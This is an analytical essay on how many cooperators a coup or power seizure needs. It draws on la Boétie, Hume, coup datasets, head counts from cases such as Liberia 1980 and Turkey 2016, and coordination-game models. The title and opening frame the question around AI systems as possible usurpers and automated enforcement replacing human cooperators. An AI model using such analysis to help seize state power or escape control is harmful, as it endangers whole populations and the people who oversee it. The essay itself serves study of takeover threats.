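# How many people it takes to seize a state, and how automated enforcement changes the number

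## Who counts as a cooperator, and what is being counted

A usurper is a person, group or AI system that tries to take or keep state power outside the rules. No usurper has yet succeeded alone. Some people have to pass on orders, occupy ministries, guard prisoners and collect taxes, and many more have to refrain from interfering. A cooperator is anyone whose action, obedience or inaction the usurper needs to succeed. Political writers have asked for more than four centuries how many cooperators a ruler needs. AI systems can now take over some of the surveillance, policing, administration and armed force that regimes have always had to hire people for. Whether this lowers the number of cooperators needed, and by how much, depends on which people are counted.

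Étienne de la Boétie attempted an early count in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay he wrote as a student at Orléans in the early 1550s. He first puts four or five men closest to the tyrant, then five or six. The six have six hundred who profit under them, and the six hundred maintain six thousand, whom they promote to govern provinces and handle money. That makes 6,606 people with a post or an income to protect, and below them "a hundred thousand, and even millions" are tied to the tyrant through the same chain. La Boétie offers no evidence for these figures and probably meant them as rhetoric. The structure matters more than the figures. Each layer depends on the one above it for profit and for protection from the law, so the tyrant personally has to manage only the handful at the top. La Boétie also noticed that a peasant has done his duty once he has done what he was told,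 whereas a courtier must guess the tyrant's wishes and act on them before any order comes.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always outnumber their governors and so have force on their side, which means governors can rely only on opinion. By opinion he meant the belief that the existing government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that it protects a right to property. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his mamelukes or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume would have found la Boétie's explanation incomplete, because profit and fear work only once people already believe that others will obey. Until then, nobody hopes for a reward from a man without authority, and nobody fears him either, since one man's own strength does not reach far. Hume's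 account seems right about the first hours of a seizure, when the usurper has paid nobody and can punish few. La Boétie's explanation fits the following years better, when the usurper is handing out posts and incomes.

### Coups, self-coups, revolutions and civil wars

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier sources before choosing this definition, and each part of it excludes certain events. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations were mutineers, because they never challenged the prime minister. The Tanzanian army that drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 came from outside the Ugandan state. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister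 to resign in 2008 broke no law. The definition also excludes plots that never come into the open, partly because governments invent them to justify repression, so a list of coups based on it has no record of conspiracies that collapsed early.

Under the definition, a coup need not involve bloodshed or be started by soldiers, although people often associate both with coups. In 1962, for example, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

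Revolutions and civil wars differ from coups in where the people come from. A revolution brings in masses from outside the state, and a civil war commonly draws in large parts of the population, who need no tie to the government. The Center for Systemic Peace excludes social revolutions, popular uprisings and rebel victories from its list of coups. Coup plotters use personnel whom the state has already recruited, armed and trained to obey. In 1968 Edward Luttwak defined a coup as infiltrating a small but critical segment of the state apparatus and using it to cut the government off from the rest. His definition is the most direct on this point of the thirteen compared in *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022). The number of people in a revolution is therefore a poor guide to how many a coup needs.

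A self-coup is an attempt by a sitting leader to keep or extend power by illegal means. This is close to the oldest meaning of "coup". According to Powell and colleagues, the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used the word in 1639 for bold and lawless acts by princes in defence of their own state, and it came to include attacks on a ruler only after the French Revolution. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their list of coups, while the Cline Center at the University of Illinois includes them, along with conspiracies that never became attempts. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, compiles a separate dataset of 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Goldsmith stresses that a self-coup is rapid, though there is no sharp line between it and the slower kind of takeover, in which an incumbent gathers power through many small, nearly legal steps.

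The leader of a self-coup has a head start in gathering cooperators, because the police and the ministries already obey. But the leader needs them to keep obeying after the orders become illegal.

### Five numbers

The question "How many people does it take?" can refer to any of five groups, which differ in what their members must do and for how long.

The plotting core consists of the people who know of the plan before the seizure starts. Their part is to keep it secret from the first conversation until the first overt move, which may be months later. Once the seizure is under way, everybody knows about it, so the size of the core no longer matters for secrecy.

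The next group is the active force, the people who carry out the seizure, usually over some hours or a few days. It can include a great many unwitting cooperators, people who do not know whose plan they are serving, whereas everyone in the plotting core knows the plan by definition.

Armed bystanders are the soldiers and police outside the active force who could stop the seizure. The usurper must get them to stand aside or join. Standing aside requires very little of them, but they have to keep doing it until one side has clearly won, and they can change their minds at any time before then.

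The winning coalition is a term from selectorate theory, an account of how rulers survive in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines it as the smallest group of supporters, of size W, that a sitting leader must keep to stay in office. Its members come from the selectorate, of size S, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate; under an autocrat it may be the people with the military rank or party membership to make and break leaders. Coalition members must back the ruler against any challenger for as long as the rule lasts. Most of the selectorate need do nothing, but they matter because the ruler or a rival could build a different coalition from them.

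Last, the enforcement staff are the soldiers, police, informers and officials who carry out a regime's orders day by day. They must keep obeying indefinitely. They may strongly dislike the ruler and have no say in who rules, but the regime can tolerate this as long as they do their work. In la Boétie's pyramid, the six at the top look like members of a winning coalition, and many of the six thousand look like enforcement staff.

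### An invented state

An imaginary state, with all figures invented, makes the differences easier to see. It has 10 million people, an army of 20,000, and police and security services of 40,000.

| Group | What its members must do | For how long | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting core | Know, and keep the secret | Until the seizure begins | 20 |
| Active force | Act | Hours or days | 500 |
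| Armed bystanders | Stand aside or join | Until one side has won | 59,500 |
| Winning coalition (W) | Support the ruler | As long as the rule lasts | 200 |
| Enforcement staff | Obey | Every day of the rule | 60,000 |

The selectorate in this state has 10,000 members, and one in fifty of them belongs to the winning coalition. The enforcement staff number at least 60,000, counting the army, police and security services but not civilian officials or outside informers. Two of the figures in the table follow from the others if the active force of 500 comes entirely from the army and the security services, and all 20 plotters are officers who take part. In that case, 480 of the 500 need not know the plan in advance, and 59,500 armed people remain who might intervene.

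Seizing this state takes 20 people (one resident in 500,000) or 60,000 (six in every thousand), depending on which group is counted. The groups overlap, so their sizes can't be added together. A colonel could belong to four of the five groups by helping to plan the plot, leading a column on the night, joining the ruler's inner circle and continuing to command troops. The armed bystanders and the enforcement staff are almost entirely the same people. These 59,500 people only had to do nothing on the first night, but they have to turn up for work the week after.

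The figures for armed bystanders and enforcement staff also have to be read differently from the rest. W is a minimum, so the ruler is in danger if support drops below 200. But 59,500 is the size of a pool, and the usurper does not need everyone in it. Some units can resist and lose, and others may be too far away to matter. A regime can likewise survive many deserters and idle clerks. Knowing the size of either group is not enough to determine what share of it must comply.

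### Three hard cases

As a rough test, someone is a cooperator if the usurper needs them, meaning that the seizure would fail or the regime would fall if that person and others in the same position acted differently. The test has to consider these people together because hardly any soldier or clerk is decisive alone.

The first case is a soldier who believes he is on an exercise. *Turkish soldiers deny involvement in coup plot, told it was a 'drill'* (Chappell, 2016) reports that, after the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, soldiers at Istanbul's Atatürk Airport testified that they had thought they were on a drill and understood what was happening only when people climbed onto their tanks. Commanders reportedly told student soldiers from the Kuleli military high school the same thing. The students seized weapons from officers at a police station, and ten people died after a gun battle broke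 out. Soldiers under arrest have a reason to claim they were deceived, but eNCA's *Wrong place, wrong time*, a report on a young cadet later jailed for life, also describes superiors telling trainee pilots at another base that they were joining an anti-terror exercise.

If the accounts are true, these soldiers belonged to the active force but not to the plotting core. Their ignorance did not make them less useful to the plotters, so they count as cooperators whether or not a court would find them guilty. But a soldier can stop being an unwitting cooperator within a minute. When civilians climb onto his tank, he has to decide whether to carry on, and from then on the plotters need his willingness as well as his obedience.

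A general who waits to see who wins is an armed bystander, whichever side he privately favors. Officers wait because they do not want to end up on the losing side, according to a review in Australian Outlook of Naunihal Singh's book on coups. The review describes this as part of a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. There were many armed bystanders in Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920, when a general and a provincial official seized Berlin with irregular troops. Some army units outside the capital backed the putsch, some stayed loyal, and others waited to see what would happen, according to Swarthmore College's database of nonviolent campaigns. German History in Documents and Images reports that some officers refused the plotters' orders, but the army did nothing to halt the seizure. By the test above, that inaction was cooperation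 for as long as it lasted.

A general with 3,000 soldiers could count as one cooperator or as 3,000. The general's decision may keep all of them in barracks, so a usurper who persuades him may need to persuade nobody else. That holds only while the soldiers follow him. On the fourth night of the putsch, a battalion in Berlin mutinied, arrested its officers and declared for the constitutional government, which illustrates Hume's point about the praetorians. It is safer to count the soldiers and record separately how many commanders' decisions hold them in place.

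The technician who keeps the power on fits the scheme worst. He gives no orders, carries no weapon, and would do the same job under any government. Yet people like him did much to defeat the Kapp Putsch, which collapsed in less than five days, too soon to count as a success under the seven-day rule. More than 12 million workers went on strike, according to German History in Documents and Images, and the bureaucracy refused to carry out the plotters' orders. Berlin lost gas, electricity and water. Swarthmore College's account adds that officials at the state bank would not sign the forms to release money, and that when the plotters ordered their own representatives to take it by force, they refused too.

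The bank officials were state employees who refused orders, so they belong with the enforcement staff. An electrician at a power station does not, unless the regime directs his work as part of its control over the population. He can be a cooperator and still fall outside all five groups. Including him would mean including the baker and the tram driver too, and the count would approach la Boétie's millions. The German figure of 12 million is the number of people who stopped work. It doesn't show how many such people a usurper needs, because a much smaller strike in the right places might have done as much. The number needed also depends on who else can do the job. The artist Käthe Kollwitz noted in her diary that the western districts of Berlin had electric light during the strike because schoolchildren and students were doing emergency work, while her own working-class district was completely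 dark at night.

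## How many people past coups took

Political scientists have listed coups carefully but have rarely counted the participants. Their lists show how often coups happen, how often they succeed and, more recently, who leads them. Head counts have to come from trial records, government statements and histories of single cases, and they vary a lot in quality.

### What the datasets contain

Powell and Thyne list 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Their fourteen sources listed 1,259 distinct alleged coups, and they rejected 809. Many were rebel offensives, protests or plots that never came into the open. In 171 cases they found no evidence of any action against the regime. The final list has 169 attempts in Africa and 145 in the Americas, but only 12 in Europe. Coups became rarer after the mid-1960s but no less likely to succeed. Of the last 18 attempts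 in the dataset, from 2003 onward, 12 succeeded.

Powell and Thyne have kept adding events to their data, and a later tally in *coups and regimes* has 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, dates the 245 successes to the years from 1950 to 2024. This comes to about one attempt per country every 25 years. About half of all attempts succeeded, but the rate varies widely between countries. In Bolivia, 11 of 23 attempts succeeded, while all 13 in Venezuela failed. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger that took place that day. They also announced substantial revisions to the data, so these totals are likely to change.

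The largest registry is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. Version 2.2.2, from February 2026, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. It is larger partly because it covers more kinds of event, and partly because its staff have reviewed events that other researchers had rejected. In 2025 they added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

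Lists with nearly the same total can contain different events. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 military coups and attempts between 1950 and 2017, against 475 in Powell and Thyne's data for the same years, but it drops 34 of their events and adds 37 others. It also requires plotters to hold power for ten days, rather than seven, before a coup counts as a success. The success rate depends on such choices. In the paper's comparison of six datasets, the Center for Systemic Peace has 210 successes in 530 attempts, or 40 percent, while Naunihal Singh has 238 in 471, or 51 percent, for the years from 1950 to 2000.

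Several newer datasets describe the people behind each coup. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) argues that earlier global datasets lacked information on who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers are the largest group, and civilians led only a few. None of these datasets includes a systematic count of participants, so an attempt by a dozen sergeants and one by a whole general staff each take up one row.

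### Reported head counts

The table below gives reported numbers for six attempts. The figure for the plotting core is often the size of the council the plotters set up, which is only a rough proxy for how many people knew of the plan.

| Attempt | Plotting core | Active force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1969 | 12 (ruling council) | No figure | Succeeded |
| Liberia, 1980 | 18 | 18 | Succeeded |
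| Turkey, 1980 | 5 (ruling council) | No figure | Succeeded |
| Japan, 1936 | No figure | More than 1,000 | Failed |
| Turkey, 2016 | 38 (alleged council) to 221 (suspected plotters) | 8,651 | Failed |
| Niger, 2026 | No figure | "Hundreds" | Failed |

Liberia's 1980 coup had the smallest active force among the cases that have a figure for it. *April 12, 1980*, an eyewitness account from Liberia Past and Present, puts the number of plotters at 18. *1980 coup*, from the same source, reports that 17 soldiers entered the presidential mansion under the command of Samuel Doe, a master sergeant. The two figures agree if Doe was the eighteenth. The plotting core and the active force were the same people. The figure of 18 excludes the rest of the Liberian army, who were armed bystanders.

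Ghana's 1981 coup may have been similar. Singh's *Seizing Power* treats it as a coup from the bottom of the military. The table omits both this coup and the one that removed Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 because reliable head counts are hard to find.

The figures for Libya and for Turkey in 1980 count only the people who took power. In Libya, young officers under Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the monarchy and then ruled through a council of 12 officers, according to Timoneda. In Turkey, the chief of the general staff and his fellow commanders formed a council of five. In *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (2018), Hale classifies this as an uncontested coup, meaning that the top commanders led it and the ranks below carried out their orders. Five is almost certainly too low for the plotting core, because staff officers must have helped prepare those orders. The active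 force is hard to define when an entire army is following its normal chain of command.

When an army's top commanders make the demand, they may hardly need an active force. In 1971 the Turkish armed forces removed a prime minister with a written memorandum that threatened a takeover. According to Hale, they had made no actual preparations for one. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes that Thailand's army used no tanks in its coup of May 2014. In such cases the number of people who act is a poor guide to the number whose compliance the plotters rely on.

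In February 1936, a group of lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo in an attempted coup (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). The senior generals were divided at first, but the emperor ordered them to put the rising down, and within four days the soldiers were deserting.

Turkey in 2016 has the most detailed count and is the only case in the table where the same official source covers both the participants and the armed forces as a whole. Twelve days after the attempt, the Turkish General Staff announced that 8,651 military personnel had joined it. That is 1.5 percent of the total staff of 570,111 that Bianet reports, or 2.1 percent of the 410,000 active frontline personnel that Hale gives. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*, 1,676 of them were rank-and-file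 soldiers and 1,214 were military students. These two groups made up a third of the participants and were the most likely to have believed that they were on an exercise, as some of them later testified.

The group of plotters was much smaller. When the trials opened in March 2017, prosecutors named 221 suspected plotters and described 38 of them as members of the council that was to take power. If all 221 knew of the plan and nobody else did, there was one plotter for about every 39 participants. Both assumptions are doubtful, because some of the accused may be innocent and other officers may have known part of the plan without being charged.

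The attempt in Niger is the most recent and the least certain. Soldiers fought forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, in the capital for several hours on 29 August 2026. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports that state media put the attackers at "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". The defence ministry gave no number. Xinhua's *Mutiny attempt in Niger's capital brought under control* (2026) reports that the ministry described a mutiny, and that the ruling council said a group of soldiers had tried to detain their comrades at an air base. Salah Ben Hammou's analysis in allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), calls it an apparent attempt to seize power. The label matters because Powell and Thyne leave out mutinies.

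Analysts and diplomats told the Associated Press that Russia's Africa Corps had also supported the loyal troops in Niger from the air and on the ground (*Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny in Niger's capital*, 2026). A count of a country's own soldiers and police can therefore miss some of the armed people who might stop a seizure.

In the table, the attempt by 18 people succeeded and every attempt by hundreds or thousands of people failed. These six cases don't show that small forces do better, because they are far too few and are not a random sample. Small failures are also harder to find, since a failed attempt by 18 sergeants might get only a brief mention in a newspaper, while failures with large forces lead to trials and official counts.

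### Rank and success

Coup attempts succeeded more often when their leaders held higher rank, though the datasets cannot link success to the size of the force. Singh sorted the attempts in his dataset by whether they came from the top of the military, usually under generals; the middle, under majors and colonels; or the bottom, under captains, sergeants or ordinary soldiers. According to Hale, attempts from the top succeeded almost 70 percent of the time, those from the middle just over 40 percent, and those from the bottom under 30 percent.

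Albrecht and colleagues found an even wider gap when they sorted leaders by political position. Their "elite officers" already belong to the political elite, as defence ministers, service chiefs or members of a ruling junta. All other leaders are "combat officers", whatever their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was a colonel in both his Egyptian coups, but he was an outsider in 1952 and a member of the junta in 1954. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29 percent (about 83 of 286).

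Turkey's history fits the pattern fairly well. In 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital, but the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down. He tried again the following year with less support and failed. The interventions by the top commanders in 1971 and 1980 both achieved their aims. In 1960 a group of middle-ranking officers succeeded even though the chief of the general staff opposed them, but they had recruited four generals at a late stage.

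A coup can fail even with the support of the top military leadership, as the Soviet attempt of August 1991 did. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points this out, and also objects that Singh includes a self-coup, in Ghana in 1975, which most researchers would not count as a coup. If many of the attempts from the top are self-coups, they probably raise the success rate for that group, because a sitting leader starts with an advantage. Orbach objects that Singh's sample begins in 1950, so it is dominated by African and Latin American coups and leaves out those of interwar Europe, China and Japan.

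It is also unclear why rank matters. Singh believes that senior officers find it easier to make others expect them to win. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, replies that generals may have more hard power. Another possibility is that generals are better informed and attempt a coup only when their chances are good. The success rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

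Whichever explanation is right, rank changes how many people the plotters have to persuade. A general can order a brigade into the active force, so a small plotting core can control a large force, most of whose members know nothing in advance. A sergeant can't do this and has to win over soldiers one by one, so in a coup from the bottom the plotting core may have to be nearly as large as the active force, as it was in Liberia. If two attempts each involved 500 soldiers, one could depend on 10 people keeping the secret and the other on several hundred.

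### Civilians

The head counts in the table include only soldiers and people a military was training, but civilians have been involved in most successful military coups. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug* examines 242 successful military coups since 1950 and finds civilian support in 189 of them, or 78 percent. In the past two decades, virtually every successful military coup has had civilian support. The exceptions were mostly coups in which members of a ruling junta removed their own leader.

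The article defines support broadly. Support includes instigation before the coup, such as protests calling for the army to step in, bribes to members of the security services, or a political party's secret cells in the armed forces. It also includes consolidation during the coup and soon after, when civilians take up arms beside the soldiers, demonstrate for the new rulers or help them govern. After Niger's 2023 coup, for example, a coalition of civil society groups brought its members onto the streets, and thousands of people joined a militia in support of the junta.

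Where civilians belong in the count depends on what they did. Those who help to plan a coup belong in the plotting core. The article gives Iraq in 1963 and Sudan in 1989 as cases where political parties had built secret cells in the armed forces and later gave them the go-ahead. Counting only the officers in such a coup would leave out the people who decided when it should start. Civilians who fight alongside the soldiers belong in the active force. Those who run ministries for the new government may end up among the enforcement staff or in the winning coalition. People who only cheer in the street afterwards belong to neither the plotting core nor the active force, even if their presence discourages others from resisting.

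The figure of 189 is limited evidence of how many people a coup needs. It shows whether civilians gave support, not how many did, and it doesn't show that the coups would have failed without them, which is the test for a cooperator. A comparison with failed coups would help most, but the article leaves them out. If civilian support were just as common among failed coups, it would explain little about why coups succeed. In Brazil in January 2023, for example, supporters of the former president seized the National Congress after weeks of calling for the army to intervene, and no coup followed.

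Researchers disagree about how much civilians matter. According to the Baker Institute's article, soldiers are unlikely even to attempt a coup without some confidence in civilian backing. Orbach writes that Singh thinks civilians matter little during a coup unless they can influence officers. Orbach thinks Singh goes too far, and cites the Turkish crowds that surrounded the plotters' tanks in 2016. These positions are partly compatible, since civilians could have a large influence on whether soldiers start a coup and a smaller one on what happens in the following hours.

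### Gaps and biases in the record

A failed attempt by a few soldiers in a remote barracks is easier to miss than a change of ruler. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has a section for failed attempts that Powell and Thyne did not identify, but no such section for successes. Powell and Thyne looked for reporting bias by checking whether the events they could not verify came mainly from particular regions or periods. They found more of these events in regions with less Western news coverage, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the check covers only attempts that an earlier researcher had listed.

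A short calculation shows how much missing failures could matter. Suppose the dataset includes every success but only a fraction r of the failures. With 227 successes and 230 recorded failures, the true success rate is

227 / (227 + 230/r).

If the dataset includes every failed coup, the success rate is about 50 percent. If it includes only half of the failures, there were 460 of them, and the success rate drops to 33 percent. The correction is probably larger for small groups than for large ones, since a failed attempt by a dozen soldiers is less likely to be reported than a battle in the capital. The success rate of just under 30 percent for coups from the bottom ranks may therefore be too high.

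Plots that end before anyone acts are even harder to count. According to Orbach, a society of middle-ranking Japanese officers twice abandoned plans for a coup in the early 1930s after senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Neither plan would appear in a list of overt attempts. Powell and Thyne's list also omits an alleged plot in Haiti, for which the government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000. The Cline Center fills part of this gap by recording 281 conspiracies. Realized coups make up 54 percent of the realized and attempted coups in its data, but 41 percent if conspiracies are also counted as failures. The second figure is still a guess at the real success rate, because governments invent some plots and never discover others.

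Abandoned plots also distort the head counts. Most people who attempt a coup think they have enough support, while groups that think they are too small give up before trying. The recorded cases can therefore show that a certain number was enough in certain conditions, but they offer little evidence about how many would have been too few.

Most head counts also come from whoever held power afterwards. The Turkish General Staff put participation in the 2016 attempt at 1.5 percent. The figures for generals are much higher and vary with what is counted. The Washington Institute estimated early on that about 20 percent of generals took part. Prosecutors charged 99 of 356 generals and admirals, or 28 percent, according to Hale. Al-Monitor's *Turkey coup attempt shows army within army* (2016) reports that the authorities had detained 124 of 358, or 35 percent, by 21 July. They later dismissed 149,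 which Carnegie Endowment (2017) puts at 46 percent of the top ranks.

The higher figures probably reflect the size of the purge more than the size of the coup. According to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis, the scale of the dismissals made no sense as a response to the plot, and many of the dismissed generals had been on duty at NATO installations abroad that night. A surviving government has reason to give a low count when it wants to look secure and a high one when it wants to remove its rivals. Successful plotters also have motives to misstate the number. Liberia's 18 plotters were also the founding members of its new ruling council, so anyone who helped but received no seat may not have been counted.

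### The range that the record supports

Judging by the reported cases, the plotting core numbers between about a dozen and about two hundred people. The lower figure comes from Libya and Liberia, and the upper from the Turkish prosecutors' list of suspects. A core of fewer than ten seems possible when it includes the highest commanders. Five men took power in Turkey in 1980, but that case does not prove it because others must have known about the plot.

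The range for the active force is much wider, from 18 people to more than 8,000. Liberia is the only success in the table with a figure for the active force. It shows that fewer than 20 people have been enough at least once, in a small country, but not how often such a group would succeed. The Turkish attempt failed with 8,651 people, so a coup might need even more. It involved about 2 percent of the armed forces, and there is too little data to say whether that share is typical. The 20 plotters and 500 participants in the invented state of 10 million people both fall within these ranges.

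Neither range includes armed people who did not take part. In Turkey, by the General Staff's figures, about 561,000 members of the armed forces did not join the attempt, or 65 for each one who did.

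## Why a small force can be enough

The 18 soldiers who took power in Liberia in 1980 could not have beaten the rest of the army in a fight. Researchers explain outcomes like this by treating a coup as a battle, a vote among officers, or a coordination game.

### Battle, vote or coordination game

The account of coups as battles comes mainly from Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968. As Orbach summarizes it, the two sides' relative strength and skill decide the outcome, and a small force can make up for its size with secrecy and speed. Naunihal Singh objects that a coup is unlike a war because both sides want to rule the same country and neither wants to ruin it, so they avoid heavy force, and the side that starts losing usually surrenders or runs. Singh also interviewed officers who were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. According to The Strategy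 Bridge, this helps explain why coups rarely kill many people.

Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) attributes to Luttwak the idea that a small group seizes power rapidly and the rest of the government and the population then quickly accept the new authorities. "Battle" may be too narrow a label for this view, because the acceptance is not a matter of fighting. In *Why the coup was doomed from the start*, his column on the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, Luttwak blamed the failure on forces outside the plot that remained free to act.

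In the second account, officers choose the side they think is right, and the side with more support among them wins. Orbach once heard a historian describe the 20 July 1944 attempt to overthrow Hitler as the last ballot in Nazi Germany, in which only the generals voted, almost all of them for Hitler. Singh rejects this account because most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with the side they took. But officers who backed a coup have reason to claim later that they were only protecting their men.

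Singh explains coups as coordination games, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join. A plot therefore succeeds if officers come to believe it has already succeeded. According to Sutton, Singh calls creating this belief "making a fact". Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* adds that officers must believe that almost everybody in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor.

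Singh builds on a game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather match than differ. Suppose one officer is loyal to the government and another favors the plotters, with invented payoffs. Both get 0 if they end up on opposite sides. If both back the coup, the loyal officer gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both back the government, the loyal officer gets 2 and the other gets 1. Let p be the loyal officer's estimate of the probability that the other will back the coup. His expected payoff is p from backing the coup and 2(1 − p) from backing the government, so he joins the coup if p is above two-thirds. If the plotters can raise p from one-half to three-quarters, they gain his troops without having to defeat him, even though he still prefers the government.

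### Moscow, August 1991

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is a good test of the three accounts, because the plotters included the men who commanded the armed forces. An emergency committee of eight, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, moved against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted from the White House, the Russian parliament building. Singh argues that the plotters had far more power than Yeltsin's side, so they should have won if a coup were a battle.

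A vote among senior officers should also have favored the plotters, although *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) gives mixed evidence of the officers' support. Commanders obeyed the order to bring troops into Moscow, and nobody refused a task at the meeting to plan an assault on the White House. But Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he had thought the assault a "dubious idea" and kept quiet. He and the head of the air force were also negotiating privately with Yeltsin, and promised him they would defy an order to attack. Which side their votes would have counted for depends on whether they are judged by their conduct in the meeting or by what they told Yeltsin.

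According to Singh, Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey, and they called off the assault. The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* describes how Yeltsin's men persuaded a major to move six tanks, which had no ammunition, close to the White House. Officers on Yeltsin's side then telephoned friends in the military to say that part of the division had changed sides, and this caused panic in the Defence Ministry.

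*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* puts more weight on the crowds. Only a few troops went over to Yeltsin, and Yazov ordered his forces to halt on the night of 20 August after a deputy told him how many people were defending the building. An assault would have meant heavy bloodshed and possibly civil war. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) adds a more self-interested motive. The plotters would not put their orders in writing, and officers suspected the army would again take the blame for any deaths.

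These explanations overlap. A large crowd gives each commander more to lose by attacking, and also a reason to expect that the others will refuse to fire. The case is therefore strong evidence against a pure battle account, but it is unclear how much of the refusal came from expectations about other officers and how much from dislike of the order itself. The commander of the Leningrad military district fits Singh's theory best. He went on television to announce the state of emergency, and by the early hours of 21 August, when the coup was clearly failing, he had become neutral.

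### Where expectations come from

Officers need a reason to believe that others will join a coup. Orbach argues that ideology often provides one, and that Singh is wrong to leave ideology out. In the early afternoon of 20 July 1944, the plotters against Hitler influenced many German officers by assuring them that the whole army supported the plot. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to abandon the plot. Both sides had assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so the plotters' claim was no longer credible. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think that the rebels would win, until the emperor threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. His intervention changed what every officer could expect of the others, but only because they all regarded his word as final.

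Both cases are compatible with a coordination game. Each officer can use ideology to predict what the rest are likely to do, even if he doesn't share it. Ghana's failed coup of 1967 is harder to explain this way. Singh thinks the plotters came close to success because confusion about what was happening discouraged senior officers from opposing them. The Strategy Bridge points out that the coup collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging. Controlling broadcasting doesn't guarantee success either. The Turkish plotters of 2016 took over the state television station, but the president still addressed the country through an aide's phone.

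Singh also finds that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did, presumably because officers there expect a coup to succeed. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that a country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one where a coup is an utter break with legitimacy. Officers in the first kind of country may give in at only a hint that a coup is under way, while the same news may lead officers in the second to expect resistance.

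### A model of who joins

In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) turn the coordination account into a model they can fit to data. The model has many potential participants, each too small to decide the outcome alone. The paper calls them citizens, but they can be officers or members of the elite.

Each player decides whether to join a coup. Those who join gain a benefit b if it succeeds and suffer a loss k if it fails. Those who stay out get 0. The coup succeeds if the share of players who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does. For values in between, the outcome depends on how many people join.

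Suppose θ is 0.4 and everyone knows it. If the players all expect each other to join, each does better by joining, and the regime falls. If they all expect each other to stay out, each does better by staying out, and the regime survives. Since either expectation would prove correct, the model cannot yet predict which outcome will happen.

Private signals remove this problem. Each player now sees θ with some error, different for each person, and joins if the signal is low enough. Somewhere there is a cutoff signal at which a player is indifferent. If P is the probability of success as that player sees it, then

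P × b = (1 − P) × k, so P = k / (b + k).

Now let the signals become very precise. A player exactly at the cutoff knows θ almost perfectly but has no idea whether most others saw a slightly lower number or a slightly higher one. Any share of joiners between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. If θ* is the highest regime strength at which the coup succeeds, the chance that at least θ* of the players join is 1 − θ*. Setting this equal to k / (b + k) gives

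θ* = b / (b + k),

or b / (1 + b) when k is 1. The regime falls if θ is at or below this threshold.

With θ = 0.4 and k = 1 as before, a benefit of b = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and the regime survives. If b rises to 1, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the regime falls. Once b passes 2/3, everyone joins instead of no one, although the regime is no weaker. A regime with θ = 0.9 falls only if the benefit is at least nine times the cost of failure.

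In the invented state with 60,000 soldiers and police, a θ of 0.4 means 24,000 of them have to join. The active force of 500 is less than 1 percent of the total, so nearly all of the 24,000 must come from the armed bystanders.

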